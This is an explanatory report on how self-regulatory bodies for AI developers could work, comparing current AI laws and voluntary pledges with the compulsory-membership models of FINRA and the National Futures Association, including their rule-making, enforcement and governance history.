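# Self-regulatory bodies of AI developers and how regulators can reach their unlicensed members

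## What self-regulation is and how rules reach a firm without a licence

Self-regulation is an arrangement in which the firms of an industry write rules for their own conduct and enforce them on one another, sometimes in place of a government and sometimes under its supervision. Brokers, nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers have done this for decades. Developers of advanced AI models are now building similar bodies, and several proposals for governing them borrow from finance. The financial approach is difficult to apply to AI because a broker needs a public permit to trade, which the authority that granted it can take away, while an AI developer needs no permit to train a model. A regulator therefore has to find another way to influence the developer.

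### Consortium, SRO and supervised SRO

Private rule-making bodies differ mainly in whether firms must join, who approves the rules, and what happens to a firm that breaks them.

A consortium is a voluntary association of companies with no legal power over its members beyond what they agree to. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, to which most of the leading AI developers belong. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) writes rules for an industry and enforces them on its members. American nuclear operators set one up after the accident at Three Mile Island. In a supervised SRO, a government agency must approve the rules and penalties or can overturn them. The usual example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which every US brokerage firm must join.

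| | Must firms join? | Who approves the rules? | What happens to a firm that breaks them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | No | The members | At most it loses its membership |
| SRO | Sometimes | The body itself | The body applies its own penalties, up to expulsion |
| Supervised SRO | Usually, by statute | A public agency | Penalties up to a bar from the trade, with appeal to the agency and the courts |

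Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, says the Frontier Model Forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Some designs don't fit a single row of the table. Under one scheme that Thomas discusses, membership is voluntary, but the government certifies each body and can withdraw the certificate from the whole membership after one member's safety lapse. In the United States, a constitutional rule called the private nondelegation doctrine limits how far government can hand its power to private bodies, so Thomas would give a public agency the final say on both rules and enforcement.

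### A licence, a statute and a promise

The word "regulated" is applied to firms in very different positions. A licensed firm needs a public authority's permission to do business and can lose it. Other firms need no permission but have duties under a statute, and pay a fine if they neglect them. Others have only made promises, and answer for them to customers, staff and the press.

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction that hosts a leading AI developer licenses the development of frontier models, those at or near the highest current level of capability. The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026, provides for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental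 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An early draft would have made the vetting compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, does not accept the official description and treats the framework as a licence in practice. Outsiders can hardly settle the point because they cannot read the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished it in August but did not publish it, and it was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October. A voluntary scheme can work like a licence if officials punish refusal by other means. As the order is written, though, a developer that declines to take part breaks no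 law.

Congress has not changed this. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) describes several bills in circulation but no consensus on which ideas could become law. The accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary.

Several US states have imposed duties on AI developers by statute, and none of the three main laws requires a licence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence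 Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028 (National Law Review, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). A $3 million fine is about 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold.

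China comes closest to requiring a licence. Companies there must register large language models and generative AI services before offering them to the public, and Apple needed regulatory approval before launching its AI features on Chinese iPhones, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator for use on tablets, laptops* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that by 31 October 2026 the authorities had accepted filings for 1,245 services and registered a further 955 applications built on models already filed. Officials can take down a service that launched without registering.

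But the Chinese filing requirement applies to the public service, not to the company or the training run. Mondaq's guide for businesses, *企业AI备案了吗？*, explains that the interim measures that set the requirement exempt research and applications that a company does not offer to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without filing. California's law carries modest fines, but it does require large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that a draft law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would license high-risk AI activities but has no legal effect.

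Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called industry self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to suffice. The stronger options they listed included licences for deployment, and potentially for development. American states have since taken up the milder options, such as reporting and registration.

A "regulated member" of an AI body can therefore mean a developer that has statutory duties and faces possible fines or, in China, one whose public service needs a filing. It cannot yet mean what it means in finance, a firm that can lose its right to do business, because no member needs a licence to train models. Members' duties depend on their size and location. A single consortium could include a large developer with the full set of Californian duties, a smaller one that owes incident reports, transparency reports and whistleblower protections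 but no safety framework, and one below the computing threshold whose only obligations are its own promises.

### Four routes to a firm

The simplest way to reach a firm without a licence is through a law that applies to it directly. SB 53 applies to developers in this way, just as a speed limit applies to every driver, including one who never passed a test. But Thomas argues that a framework calibrated for one generation of model would need substantial revision for the next, and legislatures seldom work that quickly.

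A firm can also take on rules by contract when it joins a body. An amateur football club that fields an ineligible player pays the league's fine because it accepted the league's rules when it joined. If the club thinks the fine is too high, it can leave and play elsewhere, so the contract's force depends largely on how much the club values its membership.

A regulator with no power over a firm may still have power over someone the firm depends on. For example, a pharmacist must refuse certain medicines to customers without a prescription, and could lose their licence for not doing so. An obligation like this is a gatekeeper duty, and the influence it gives the regulator over the unlicensed customer is indirect oversight. Chinese app stores have a similar duty to verify that AI services comply before listing them, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Such a duty doesn't reach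 a firm that can do without the gatekeeper, such as a developer that distributes its model through its own website.

The remaining route leaves the firm free to refuse the rules but withholds a benefit if it does. In the same way, a household can choose whether to fit an approved lock, and pays less for burglary insurance if it has one. For AI developers, the benefit might be a liability shield (protection from some lawsuits for firms that meet a standard), affordable insurance, or access to public contracts.

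After decades of failure, Thomas writes, cyber insurers got their customers to adopt multi-factor authentication and install software updates promptly. But these were long-established precautions that many firms had neglected, and he doubts that insurers could identify best practice for the newest AI models. The amount insurers can cover is also limited, and the whole pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million.

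Public procurement can put much more pressure on a firm. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. The designation bars defence contractors from using the company's technology, and Anthropic's lawsuit against it was still unresolved in June, according to Tom's Hardware. The case combines two routes, because the prohibition applies to the contractors while Anthropic loses the business. It also shows that a government can use its buying power without any published safety standard for the firm to meet.

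### Why competitors may want a common rule

An example with invented numbers shows why rivals might ask for rules. Two developers, A and B, share a market worth 20. Full safety testing costs a firm 2. If only one firm cuts its testing, it reaches customers first and takes 15 of the 20. Poorly tested models also cause accidents that reduce public trust in both firms, so each loses 4 if only one cuts its testing and 7 if both do.

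| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 8, B 8 | A −1, B 11 |
| **A cuts testing** | A 11, B −1 | A 3, B 3 |

If B tests, A earns 11 by cutting and 8 by testing. If B cuts, A earns 3 by cutting and loses 1 by testing. A therefore earns more by cutting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both firms cut and earn 3 each, when they would have earned 8 each if both had tested. Economists call this a collective action problem. It can arise even when neither firm is reckless, and a firm that understands the problem still can't solve it alone.

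A large enough penalty for cutting changes the outcome. Above 4, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 3 and 4, testing is better only for a firm that expects its rival to test too. The result then depends on trust, so a body that only lets members check on each other could help. Below 3, a firm still does better by cutting and accepting the penalty.

Membership matters as much as the size of the fine. Suppose the fine is 5, and A belongs to the body that levies it but B does not. If B cuts its testing, A loses 1 if it keeps testing and 2 if it cuts its own testing and pays the fine. If A resigns and cuts its testing, it earns 3. A voluntary body with strict rules therefore gives its members a reason to leave as long as a serious competitor stays outside. Thomas bases his case for compulsory membership on this point, and adds that a statute can let rivals coordinate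 on standards without antitrust liability.

The result depends on the numbers. If customers valued testing enough that the hasty firm captured only 11 of the 20, it would end with 7 and have no reason to cut testing when its rival is careful. The same is true if the courts make the firm that caused the accident bear the whole loss of 8, since 15 minus 8 is also 7. This is the argument for using liability instead of common rules. Thomas replies that a developer will discount a catastrophe it could never pay for, because a bankrupt company can pay no more than it has.

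Firms may also want common rules for the less creditable reason that compliance costs keep newcomers out. Thomas thinks this danger is small at the frontier, where the computing for a model already costs billions of dollars. That seems right for the few largest developers, but less so for a smaller company that hopes to join them.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's safety policy shows what can happen to a promise in A's position. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to rising model capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic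 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In its own, fuller account, Anthropic (2026) cited an anti-regulatory political climate and safeguards at the higher levels that one company could hardly achieve alone. For example, it cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, which judged the highest security standard "currently not possible". These reasons fit the payoff table well enough, but the table does not cover Anthropic's remaining reason, which was that its tests could no longer establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong claim that the risk was low, yet the results did not prove the risk high.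 Compulsory membership would not solve this problem, because even an SRO with full legal powers would need a threshold that someone can measure before it could order a member to stop.

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with separate statements of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and regular reports on risk, some of which outside reviewers must examine. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers concluded that the company had broken its word, and some that no laboratory's safety commitments deserve trust. But the earlier promises had some effect. Anthropic kept its commitment in May 2025, when it activated the stricter safeguards its policy called for, by its own account at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google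 DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's original one.

No outside body could penalise Anthropic for the change. State law is beginning to alter this, though only slightly. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks and to disclose any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause, but it would have had to publish a written explanation, which it did anyway.

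## FINRA: compulsory membership under a public supervisor

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause training because no outside body had the power to hold the company to it. An American brokerage firm has less freedom, because it cannot resign from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, and keep trading with the public. If it dislikes a FINRA rule, it can object before the rule takes effect, vote for different board members or appeal against a penalty.

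FINRA is a Delaware not-for-profit corporation, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for the securities markets, supervises it.

### Why a broker cannot stay outside

Section 15(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a firm that trades securities for customers to register with the SEC. Section 15(b)(8) also requires it to join a registered securities association before it can trade, unless it deals only on an exchange to which it belongs. FINRA is the only association open to such a firm, as Thomas points out, whereas a company that wants to list its shares can choose between exchanges with different rules. FINRA membership is therefore a condition of using the licence that SEC registration provides.

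Individuals must also register and pass qualification exams before they can do securities business with the public. FINRA's *Industry Snapshot* (2026) counted 639,723 registered representatives at the end of 2025. They worked for 3,184 member firms, 2,832 of which FINRA classed as small (150 representatives or fewer). During the year, 163 firms left and 98 joined. A firm that leaves has to give up the brokerage business or merge it into another member's.

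Membership in FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), was originally voluntary. According to a Cato Institute essay, the 1934 Act left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves while the SEC kept powers in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared those powers to a shotgun kept "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned". The Maloney Act of 1938 extended the arrangement to shares that dealers traded with one another outside the exchanges, and led to the creation of NASD. NASD could stop its members from giving outsiders trade discounts, so a dealer that stayed out paid the same prices as the public.

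In 1975 Congress made more of the self-regulators' rules and penalties subject to SEC approval or review. Firms could still choose direct SEC supervision instead of joining NASD until Congress removed that option in 1983. For the 45 years before that, the law did not require dealers to join, and the main pressure to do so was that nonmembers lost a commercial benefit.

### Who pays and who governs

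FINRA receives no tax money. Its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts operating revenue at $1.66 billion, after a $150 million rebate to members. About 60 per cent came from regulatory fees on member firms, 23 per cent from charges for services such as exams and registrations, and 17 per cent from contract work for other regulators. Some fees rise with trading volume and firms' income, so FINRA earns more when its members do. Its $2.3 billion reserve, built mainly from the sale of the Nasdaq stock market, makes it less dependent on any single year's fees.

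A regulator that can spend the fines it collects has a financial reason to impose them. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* says that the operating budget assumes no fines, staff pay does not depend on them, and the board can spend the money only on listed purposes, such as one-off improvements to oversight, training and investor education. In 2025 these purposes cost $84.9 million, more than the $74.2 million in fines that FINRA collected. These safeguards weaken the conflict of interest but do not remove it, because every dollar of fines spent on examiners' software, for example, is a dollar that FINRA need not take from fees or reserves.

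The board of governors approves rule proposals and the budget. In June 2026 it had 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and FINRA's chief executive. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, and each firm votes only for candidates from its own size category (FINRA, *Election Notice*, 2026). The board appoints the public governors from a nominating committee's list, according to FINRA.

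A public governor must have no material business relationship with a member firm (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*), but may have had a career in the industry. In June 2026, the public governors included a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. The chair, Scott Curtis of the brokerage group Raymond James, held an industry seat.

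### How a rule takes effect

FINRA's replacement of its day-trading rule shows how it ordinarily changes a rule. The old rule required customers who frequently bought and sold the same share within a day, using money borrowed from their broker, to keep at least $25,000 in their accounts. FINRA first reviewed whether the rule still suited modern trading and published a notice asking for comments. Firms, industry groups and investors replied. In September 2025, the board approved a replacement that applies the existing limits on borrowing to positions held during the day (FINRA, 2025). The next step was to file it with the SEC.

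Such a filing sets out the new text and the reasons for it, and the SEC publishes it for comment. This can happen quickly. FINRA filed a change to its rules on underwriting and private placements on 22 January 2026, and the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) is dated 27 January. At this stage, comments go to the SEC instead of FINRA, and FINRA can amend the proposal in response. For one amended proposal in summer 2026, FINRA listed deadlines of 4 August for comments and 18 August for rebuttals.

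Section 19(b) of the Act gives the SEC 45 days from publication to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings. The SEC can extend this to 90 days, and a contested proposal can take up to 240. The SEC must approve a rule that it finds consistent with the Act, even if it would have written a different one. By June 2026, about nine months after the board's vote, the day-trading proposal had completed the process and FINRA (2026) was advising firms on how to implement the new standards.

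Changes to fees, interpretations and administrative matters follow a faster track, as do changes that raise no controversy. The SEC (2026) issued a notice on 12 May of a fee change that FINRA had filed on 28 April, which took effect as soon as the SEC received the filing. Thomas writes that the public then has 60 days to comment, during which the SEC can reverse the change. A fee change made this way may still be important to the firms that pay the fee.

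The SEC can also rewrite a rule on its own initiative. Thomas quotes its power to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any SRO it supervises, and says that the SEC rarely edits them. FINRA still has to draft its rules with this power in mind.

Even small changes go through this procedure. AltsWire's *FINRA Board Greenlights Five Rule Proposals Under Modernization Initiative* describes a plan to stop requiring a manager's approval when an investment adviser is late in dividing a bulk order among clients. FINRA needed a board vote and an SEC filing open to public comment to drop this requirement. Thomas is probably right that the process is faster than legislation, but the day-trading rule took nine months, not counting the review before the vote, which is slow by the standards of AI development.

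### From examination to appeal

A disciplinary case usually begins with an inspection, a complaint or a suspicious pattern in trading data. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 examinations of firms it had selected by risk, worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations with a specific cause, and reviewed about 15,000 investor complaints. If the staff suspect a violation, they request documents and take testimony. Before bringing charges, they normally send a Wells notice, which tells the firm what they intend to allege and gives it a chance to reply.

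Many firms settle at this point, as Silver Oak Securities, a Tennessee firm, did in June 2025. According to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions August 2025* (2025), two of its representatives had produced at least 117 consolidated reports (summaries of a client's holdings) and kept no copies of 91 of them. Silver Oak accepted a censure and a $65,000 fine for poor supervision, without admitting or denying the findings.

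A firm or individual that contests the charges gets a hearing before a panel, usually made up of a FINRA hearing officer and two people with industry experience. The loser can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has members from inside and outside the industry. Further appeals go to the SEC and then to a federal court of appeals.

John Saad's case went through all of these stages, some of them more than once. Saad worked for an insurance company and its brokerage affiliate, and in 2006 he claimed expenses for a business trip he had not taken. His employer dismissed him. FINRA then charged him, a hearing panel barred him from the industry, and the council upheld the bar, as did the SEC in 2010. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back because the SEC had not properly considered mitigating circumstances, including his dismissal. FINRA and the SEC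 upheld the bar again. In 2017 the court returned the case a second time and told the SEC to consider whether a permanent bar was a punishment or a way to protect investors. The SEC decided that it protected investors, and the court accepted this in *Saad v. SEC* in 2020.

Fourteen years is a long time to spend on a false expense claim. The appeals forced the SEC to give better reasons but did not change the result. Appeals do change the result in other cases. On 6 June 2025, for example, the council dismissed charges that the SEC had sent back to it, in a case whose number begins with 2014.

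An appeal to the SEC normally suspends a FINRA fine, but a bar or an expulsion takes effect unless the SEC orders a delay. An expelled firm could therefore lose its customers before anyone in government had reviewed its case. Alpine Securities has challenged FINRA's power to expel it before such a review on constitutional grounds.

### Rule 8210 and its limits

FINRA's investigations depend on Rule 8210. The rule covers member firms, the people associated with them and anyone else who has accepted FINRA's jurisdiction. FINRA can require them to produce documents, open their books to inspection and testify under oath. Individuals generally remain under FINRA's jurisdiction for two years after they leave the industry.

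FINRA cannot subpoena people or firms outside its jurisdiction, so it cannot compel a broker's customer, bank or software supplier to answer questions. It can demand the broker's records of its dealings with them, including records that someone else holds but the broker controls. If it needs more than that, it has to refer the matter to an authority with wider powers. In 2025 FINRA referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

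A broker who refuses to answer FINRA's questions can expect a bar, even if the answer might have been incriminating. Thomas notes that people under investigation lack protections like those of the Fifth Amendment, which allows a person to stay silent when the government asks the questions, and that a new statute could grant such protections. The threat of a bar works only on someone who wants to remain a broker. A person who has already made enough money from a fraud can accept the bar and say nothing.

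Member firms have long complained about the breadth of FINRA's requests. Two outside experts reviewed enforcement for FINRA and published 24 recommendations on 30 June 2026. They want senior staff to approve requests and to discuss the scope with the firm beforehand, according to the National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*. They also propose that a neutral decision-maker hear objections to requests that seem too broad or burdensome. At present, a firm whose objection does not persuade the staff must comply or risk a disciplinary charge. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, promised to draw on the recommendations but said it would take time.

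### Fines, bars and expulsions

FINRA's *Key Statistics* cover the years from 2020 to 2024, and the annual report supplies the figures for 2025.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and disgorgement ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 | 77.6 |
| Restitution to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
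| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| Individuals suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |

Disgorgement is the surrender of profits from a violation. The 2025 column may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because those include cases that FINRA resolved on behalf of exchanges. According to the annual report, fines rose by $11.6 million in 2025, which implies about $66 million for 2024, not the $75.6 million in the table.

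FINRA expelled 20 of its more than 3,000 member firms in six years and barred 1,289 people. It can exclude individuals because each representative has a personal registration to lose. In a 2026 case announced in its *News Releases & Statements*, FINRA expelled the firm Reid & Rudiger and barred its two cofounders for churning, which means trading excessively in customers' accounts, usually to earn commission. If FINRA had only expelled the firm, the cofounders could have looked for work at another one.

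A few large penalties can distort the totals for fines. A single $26 million fine on Robinhood Securities made up about a third of the 2025 total, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. The number of formal actions fell by 127, or about 23 per cent, from 2024 to 2025, according to a law firm's analysis reported in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire*.

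Falling numbers could mean better conduct or weaker enforcement. Brian Rubin, a lawyer who defends firms in such cases, attributes part of the decline to a rising stock market and a shrinking number of brokers. He also says FINRA now resolves more problems with firms informally, and the annual report describes an expanded programme for doing so. FINRA cut its staff from about 4,200 to 3,700 in the same year. The statistics can't separate these causes because nobody counts the violations FINRA misses.

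### The odd-eighths scandal

In the early 1990s, American share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. A Nasdaq dealer, or market maker, quoted one price at which it would buy a share and a higher one at which it would sell, and kept the difference. That difference could be as small as 12.5 cents, but if all dealers avoided the odd eighths (one-eighth, three-eighths and so on), it could not fall below 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at unchanged quotes would then lose at least $250, instead of as little as $125.

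The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths of a dollar in 70 of the 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares they examined. The pattern did not prove an agreement, but dealers in several well-known shares, including Microsoft, began using odd eighths almost immediately after newspapers published the finding.

NASD was responsible for policing these dealers and also owned the market where they traded. In an order of 8 August 1996, the SEC found that NASD had not adequately investigated or enforced certain rules, and that market makers had undue influence over its regulatory work. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) recounts the settlement, in which NASD accepted 14 undertakings. These included substantial public and non-industry representation in its governance, and an internal audit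 function that reported to a committee without an industry majority. NASD completed its sale of Nasdaq in 2006, and a year later it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

Public supervision worked in this case, but late. The SEC used its power to restructure NASD two years after academics used price data to expose a problem that NASD, as the industry's own regulator, should have noticed first.

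### Madoff

Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm belonged to NASD and then to FINRA, and he had once been chairman of Nasdaq. In December 2008 he confessed that the investment business he ran inside the firm was a fraud, which paid earlier investors with later investors' money. His clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which never existed.

FINRA argued afterwards that its authority covered Madoff's brokerage but not his investment advice. The distinction has a basis in law, though it may look artificial when one company runs both businesses, and it still applies across the industry. Of FINRA's registered representatives, 331,802, or 52 per cent, are also registered as investment advisers. FINRA supervises their work as brokers, while the SEC or a state supervises their advice. Another 94,562 people are registered only as advisers, and FINRA has no authority over them.

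The limits of FINRA's jurisdiction do not fully explain why Madoff's fraud went undetected, because the SEC had power over both halves of the firm. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations without discovering the fraud. A public supervisor can therefore miss the same misconduct as the SRO it oversees, leaving the SRO's mistakes uncorrected.

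Thomas notes that FINRA responded by creating an office for whistleblowers. The office made it easier for a suspicious outsider to reach FINRA, but Congress did not extend FINRA's authority to investment advisers. A similar firm today would still have two supervisors, each of which sees part of the business.

### Is FINRA captured?

PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, criticizes FINRA's governance structure in its *FINRA Governance Review* for giving securities firms substantial control. At that time, public governors outnumbered industry governors by 13 to 10.

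On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it give the industry a majority on its board. The board would have 13 to 20 members, and industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two. According to Bureaucracy Times, the industry could also have majorities on the committees for nominations and regulatory policy, although the audit committee would keep its public majority. The SEC published the proposal on 10 November. FINRA must apply separately for release from the 1996 undertaking on its board's composition.

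FINRA justifies the change by citing the need for industry expertise and the sale of Nasdaq. It also says that professional staff decide on enforcement and that its adjudicators work independently of the members. The sale of Nasdaq removed one conflict of interest, since FINRA no longer owns a market whose dealers it polices. But the SEC's complaint in 1996 was also about the dealers' influence over enforcement, and brokers have as much interest in lenient enforcement now as they had then. FINRA does punish powerful members. It fined Robinhood in 2025, and in June 2026 Daniel Gallagher of Robinhood Markets, the parent company, held one of the industry seats on FINRA's board.

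Small firms complain instead that enforcement falls mainly on them. One claim is that formal actions against them rose by 90 per cent between 2020 and 2025, but FINRA says the increase was far smaller. Small firms make up almost nine-tenths of the membership, so the number of cases against them would be high even if FINRA enforced its rules impartially.

Critics on the right would transfer FINRA's work to the SEC. The conservative Heritage Foundation calls FINRA "ineffective, costly, opaque, and largely impervious to reform", as The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* (2026) reports. A bill from Representative Lisa McClain would move FINRA's rule-making, examination and enforcement powers to the SEC, but it has made little progress in Congress. An executive at a technology supplier told The Daily Upside that the brokers and advisers he had spoken to would all prefer to answer directly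 to the SEC, because the SEC has fewer rules. If the industry had fully captured FINRA, its members would have little reason to prefer the SEC. The remark also suggests that abolishing FINRA could lead to lighter supervision, whatever the bill's sponsors intend.

The charge that FINRA is opaque has some basis. As a private body, it is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request the SEC's records. It does publish its accounts, its use of fines and a monthly list of disciplinary actions. As part of a set of transparency measures, it also began issuing detailed press releases after board meetings, though it decides what goes into them.

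According to Thomas, the SEC has compared the model with the alternatives several times and has always concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risks of capture and of rules that protect established firms. The low cost is the easiest of these to verify. To replace FINRA, the SEC would need to take on the work of about 3,700 people, and it has lost hundreds of its own employees in a year. But the SEC has some financial interest in keeping the model, because FINRA's fees pay for supervision that the SEC would otherwise have to ask Congress to fund.

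Even so, the SEC is prepared to take back individual functions. On 20 November 2026 it proposed taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders and trades across the stock and options markets (SEC, 2026). The self-regulators own the database and a FINRA subsidiary operates it. The SEC cited persistent problems with cost, funding and governance, and said it would pay for its own use and operation of the system with money from Congress. Less than three weeks earlier, FINRA had asked for an industry majority on its board.

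## Traders without a licence, reached through brokers and futures firms

FINRA can question and punish only its members and the people who work for them. Many hedge funds, commodity advisers and firms that trade with their own money are not members, but few of them can trade without an intermediary. An order for shares reaches an exchange through one of the exchange's members, and an order for futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now) usually goes through a firm that holds the customer's money. Regulators have therefore placed duties on these intermediaries. Where they thought this was not enough, they have tried to supervise the traders directly, with mixed success.

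### How a boycott makes membership compulsory

The National Futures Association (NFA) is the self-regulator of the US futures industry, and a public agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), supervises it. NFA's Bylaw 1101 forbids members to do futures business with a non-member that should be registered with the CFTC. The CFTC's *Membership in a Registered Futures Association* quotes the rule that a member may not "carry an account, accept an order or handle a transaction" for such a firm.

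The boycott works because public rules compel the most important firms to join. A futures commission merchant takes customers' orders and holds their money, so most customers cannot trade without one. CFTC rules require every registered merchant to belong to a futures association, and NFA is the only one. Federal law also requires several other types of firm to register with the CFTC unless they are exempt. These include introducing brokers (who bring in customers but do not hold their money), operators of funds that trade futures, and trading advisers. For many years, no CFTC rule required these firms to join NFA.

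Suppose an adviser registered with the CFTC in those years but declined to join NFA. It had broken no public rule, but every merchant had to refuse the futures orders the adviser tried to place for clients or face discipline from NFA. The adviser therefore had to join or give up futures. Once it joined, Bylaw 1101 required it to turn away non-members too.

The wording the CFTC quotes covers only futures contracts, so a firm that dealt only in swaps, which are privately negotiated derivatives, could have avoided joining. In 2015 the CFTC adopted a rule that requires most introducing brokers, fund operators and advisers to join directly. The boycott now reinforces this legal duty instead of substituting for it.

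Other public rules make the boycott harsher for a firm that NFA has punished. Under the U.S. Code, a futures association must refuse membership to anyone who is suspended or expelled for certain rule violations, unless the CFTC approves an exception. A firm that NFA expels for such a violation cannot rejoin without that approval, and no member may trade with it in a role that requires registration.

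A body with this much power could easily use it against unwelcome competitors. CFTC regulations prohibit any single group of members from dominating an association's board, and prohibit dues that act as a barrier to entry. An association could also be too lenient, so the Commodity Exchange Act allows private parties to sue it for failing to enforce a rule it was legally required to enforce. In *Troyer v. Heneghan et al* (US District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, 2019), a plaintiff brought such a claim against NFA and lost.

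NFA relies on its members to do most of the checking. FIA (2019), the futures industry's trade association, describes Bylaw 1101 as "self-policing". As written, the bylaw imposes strict liability, so a member breaks it even if the customer lied about being registered. In practice, according to FIA, NFA considers whether the member knew or should have known that the customer needed to be registered and wasn't. Under guidance from 2012, members are expected to check each counterparty every year. Under guidance from 2015, they must also find out whether a fund's operator has delegated its investment decisions to someone else, who might need to register as well.

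The annual check is hardest with firms that are exempt from registration and must confirm the exemption each year. If a firm misses the deadline, its broker may be dealing with a firm that should be registered. NFA gave members some leeway in early 2017, according to Mondaq's *NFA Clarifies Member Obligation When Transacting Customer Business With Exempt CPO/CTAs*. A member that took reasonable steps to establish a firm's status did not violate the bylaw, but it had to contact the firm promptly and ask whether it meant to renew the exemption.

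When a member does business with an outsider, NFA can punish only the member. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *Doing Business with Non-Members* describes one such case, which NFA brought against the currency dealer Forex Capital Markets under a parallel rule for foreign exchange.

Bylaw 1101 has no effect on traders that the law does not require to register. An AI consortium could adopt the same wording, but it would first need a legal definition of the firms that its members must refuse. New York's registration requirement for large developers could supply one, though only for the developers it covers.

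### The Market Access Rule

Bylaw 1101 requires a futures firm to check who its customer is, while the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires a stockbroker to check each order a customer places.

Some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity, an arrangement known as sponsored or direct market access. In its most permissive form, the orders skipped all of the broker's checks. This saved time for firms whose computers competed to trade first, but it also meant that a faulty program at an unregulated client could flood an exchange with orders for which the broker was financially responsible. Automated trading and the growing popularity of these arrangements prompted the SEC to act, according to WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010).

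According to a summary on JD Supra, the SEC adopted the rule unanimously on 3 November 2010, and it effectively prohibits unfiltered access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders), for themselves or for clients.

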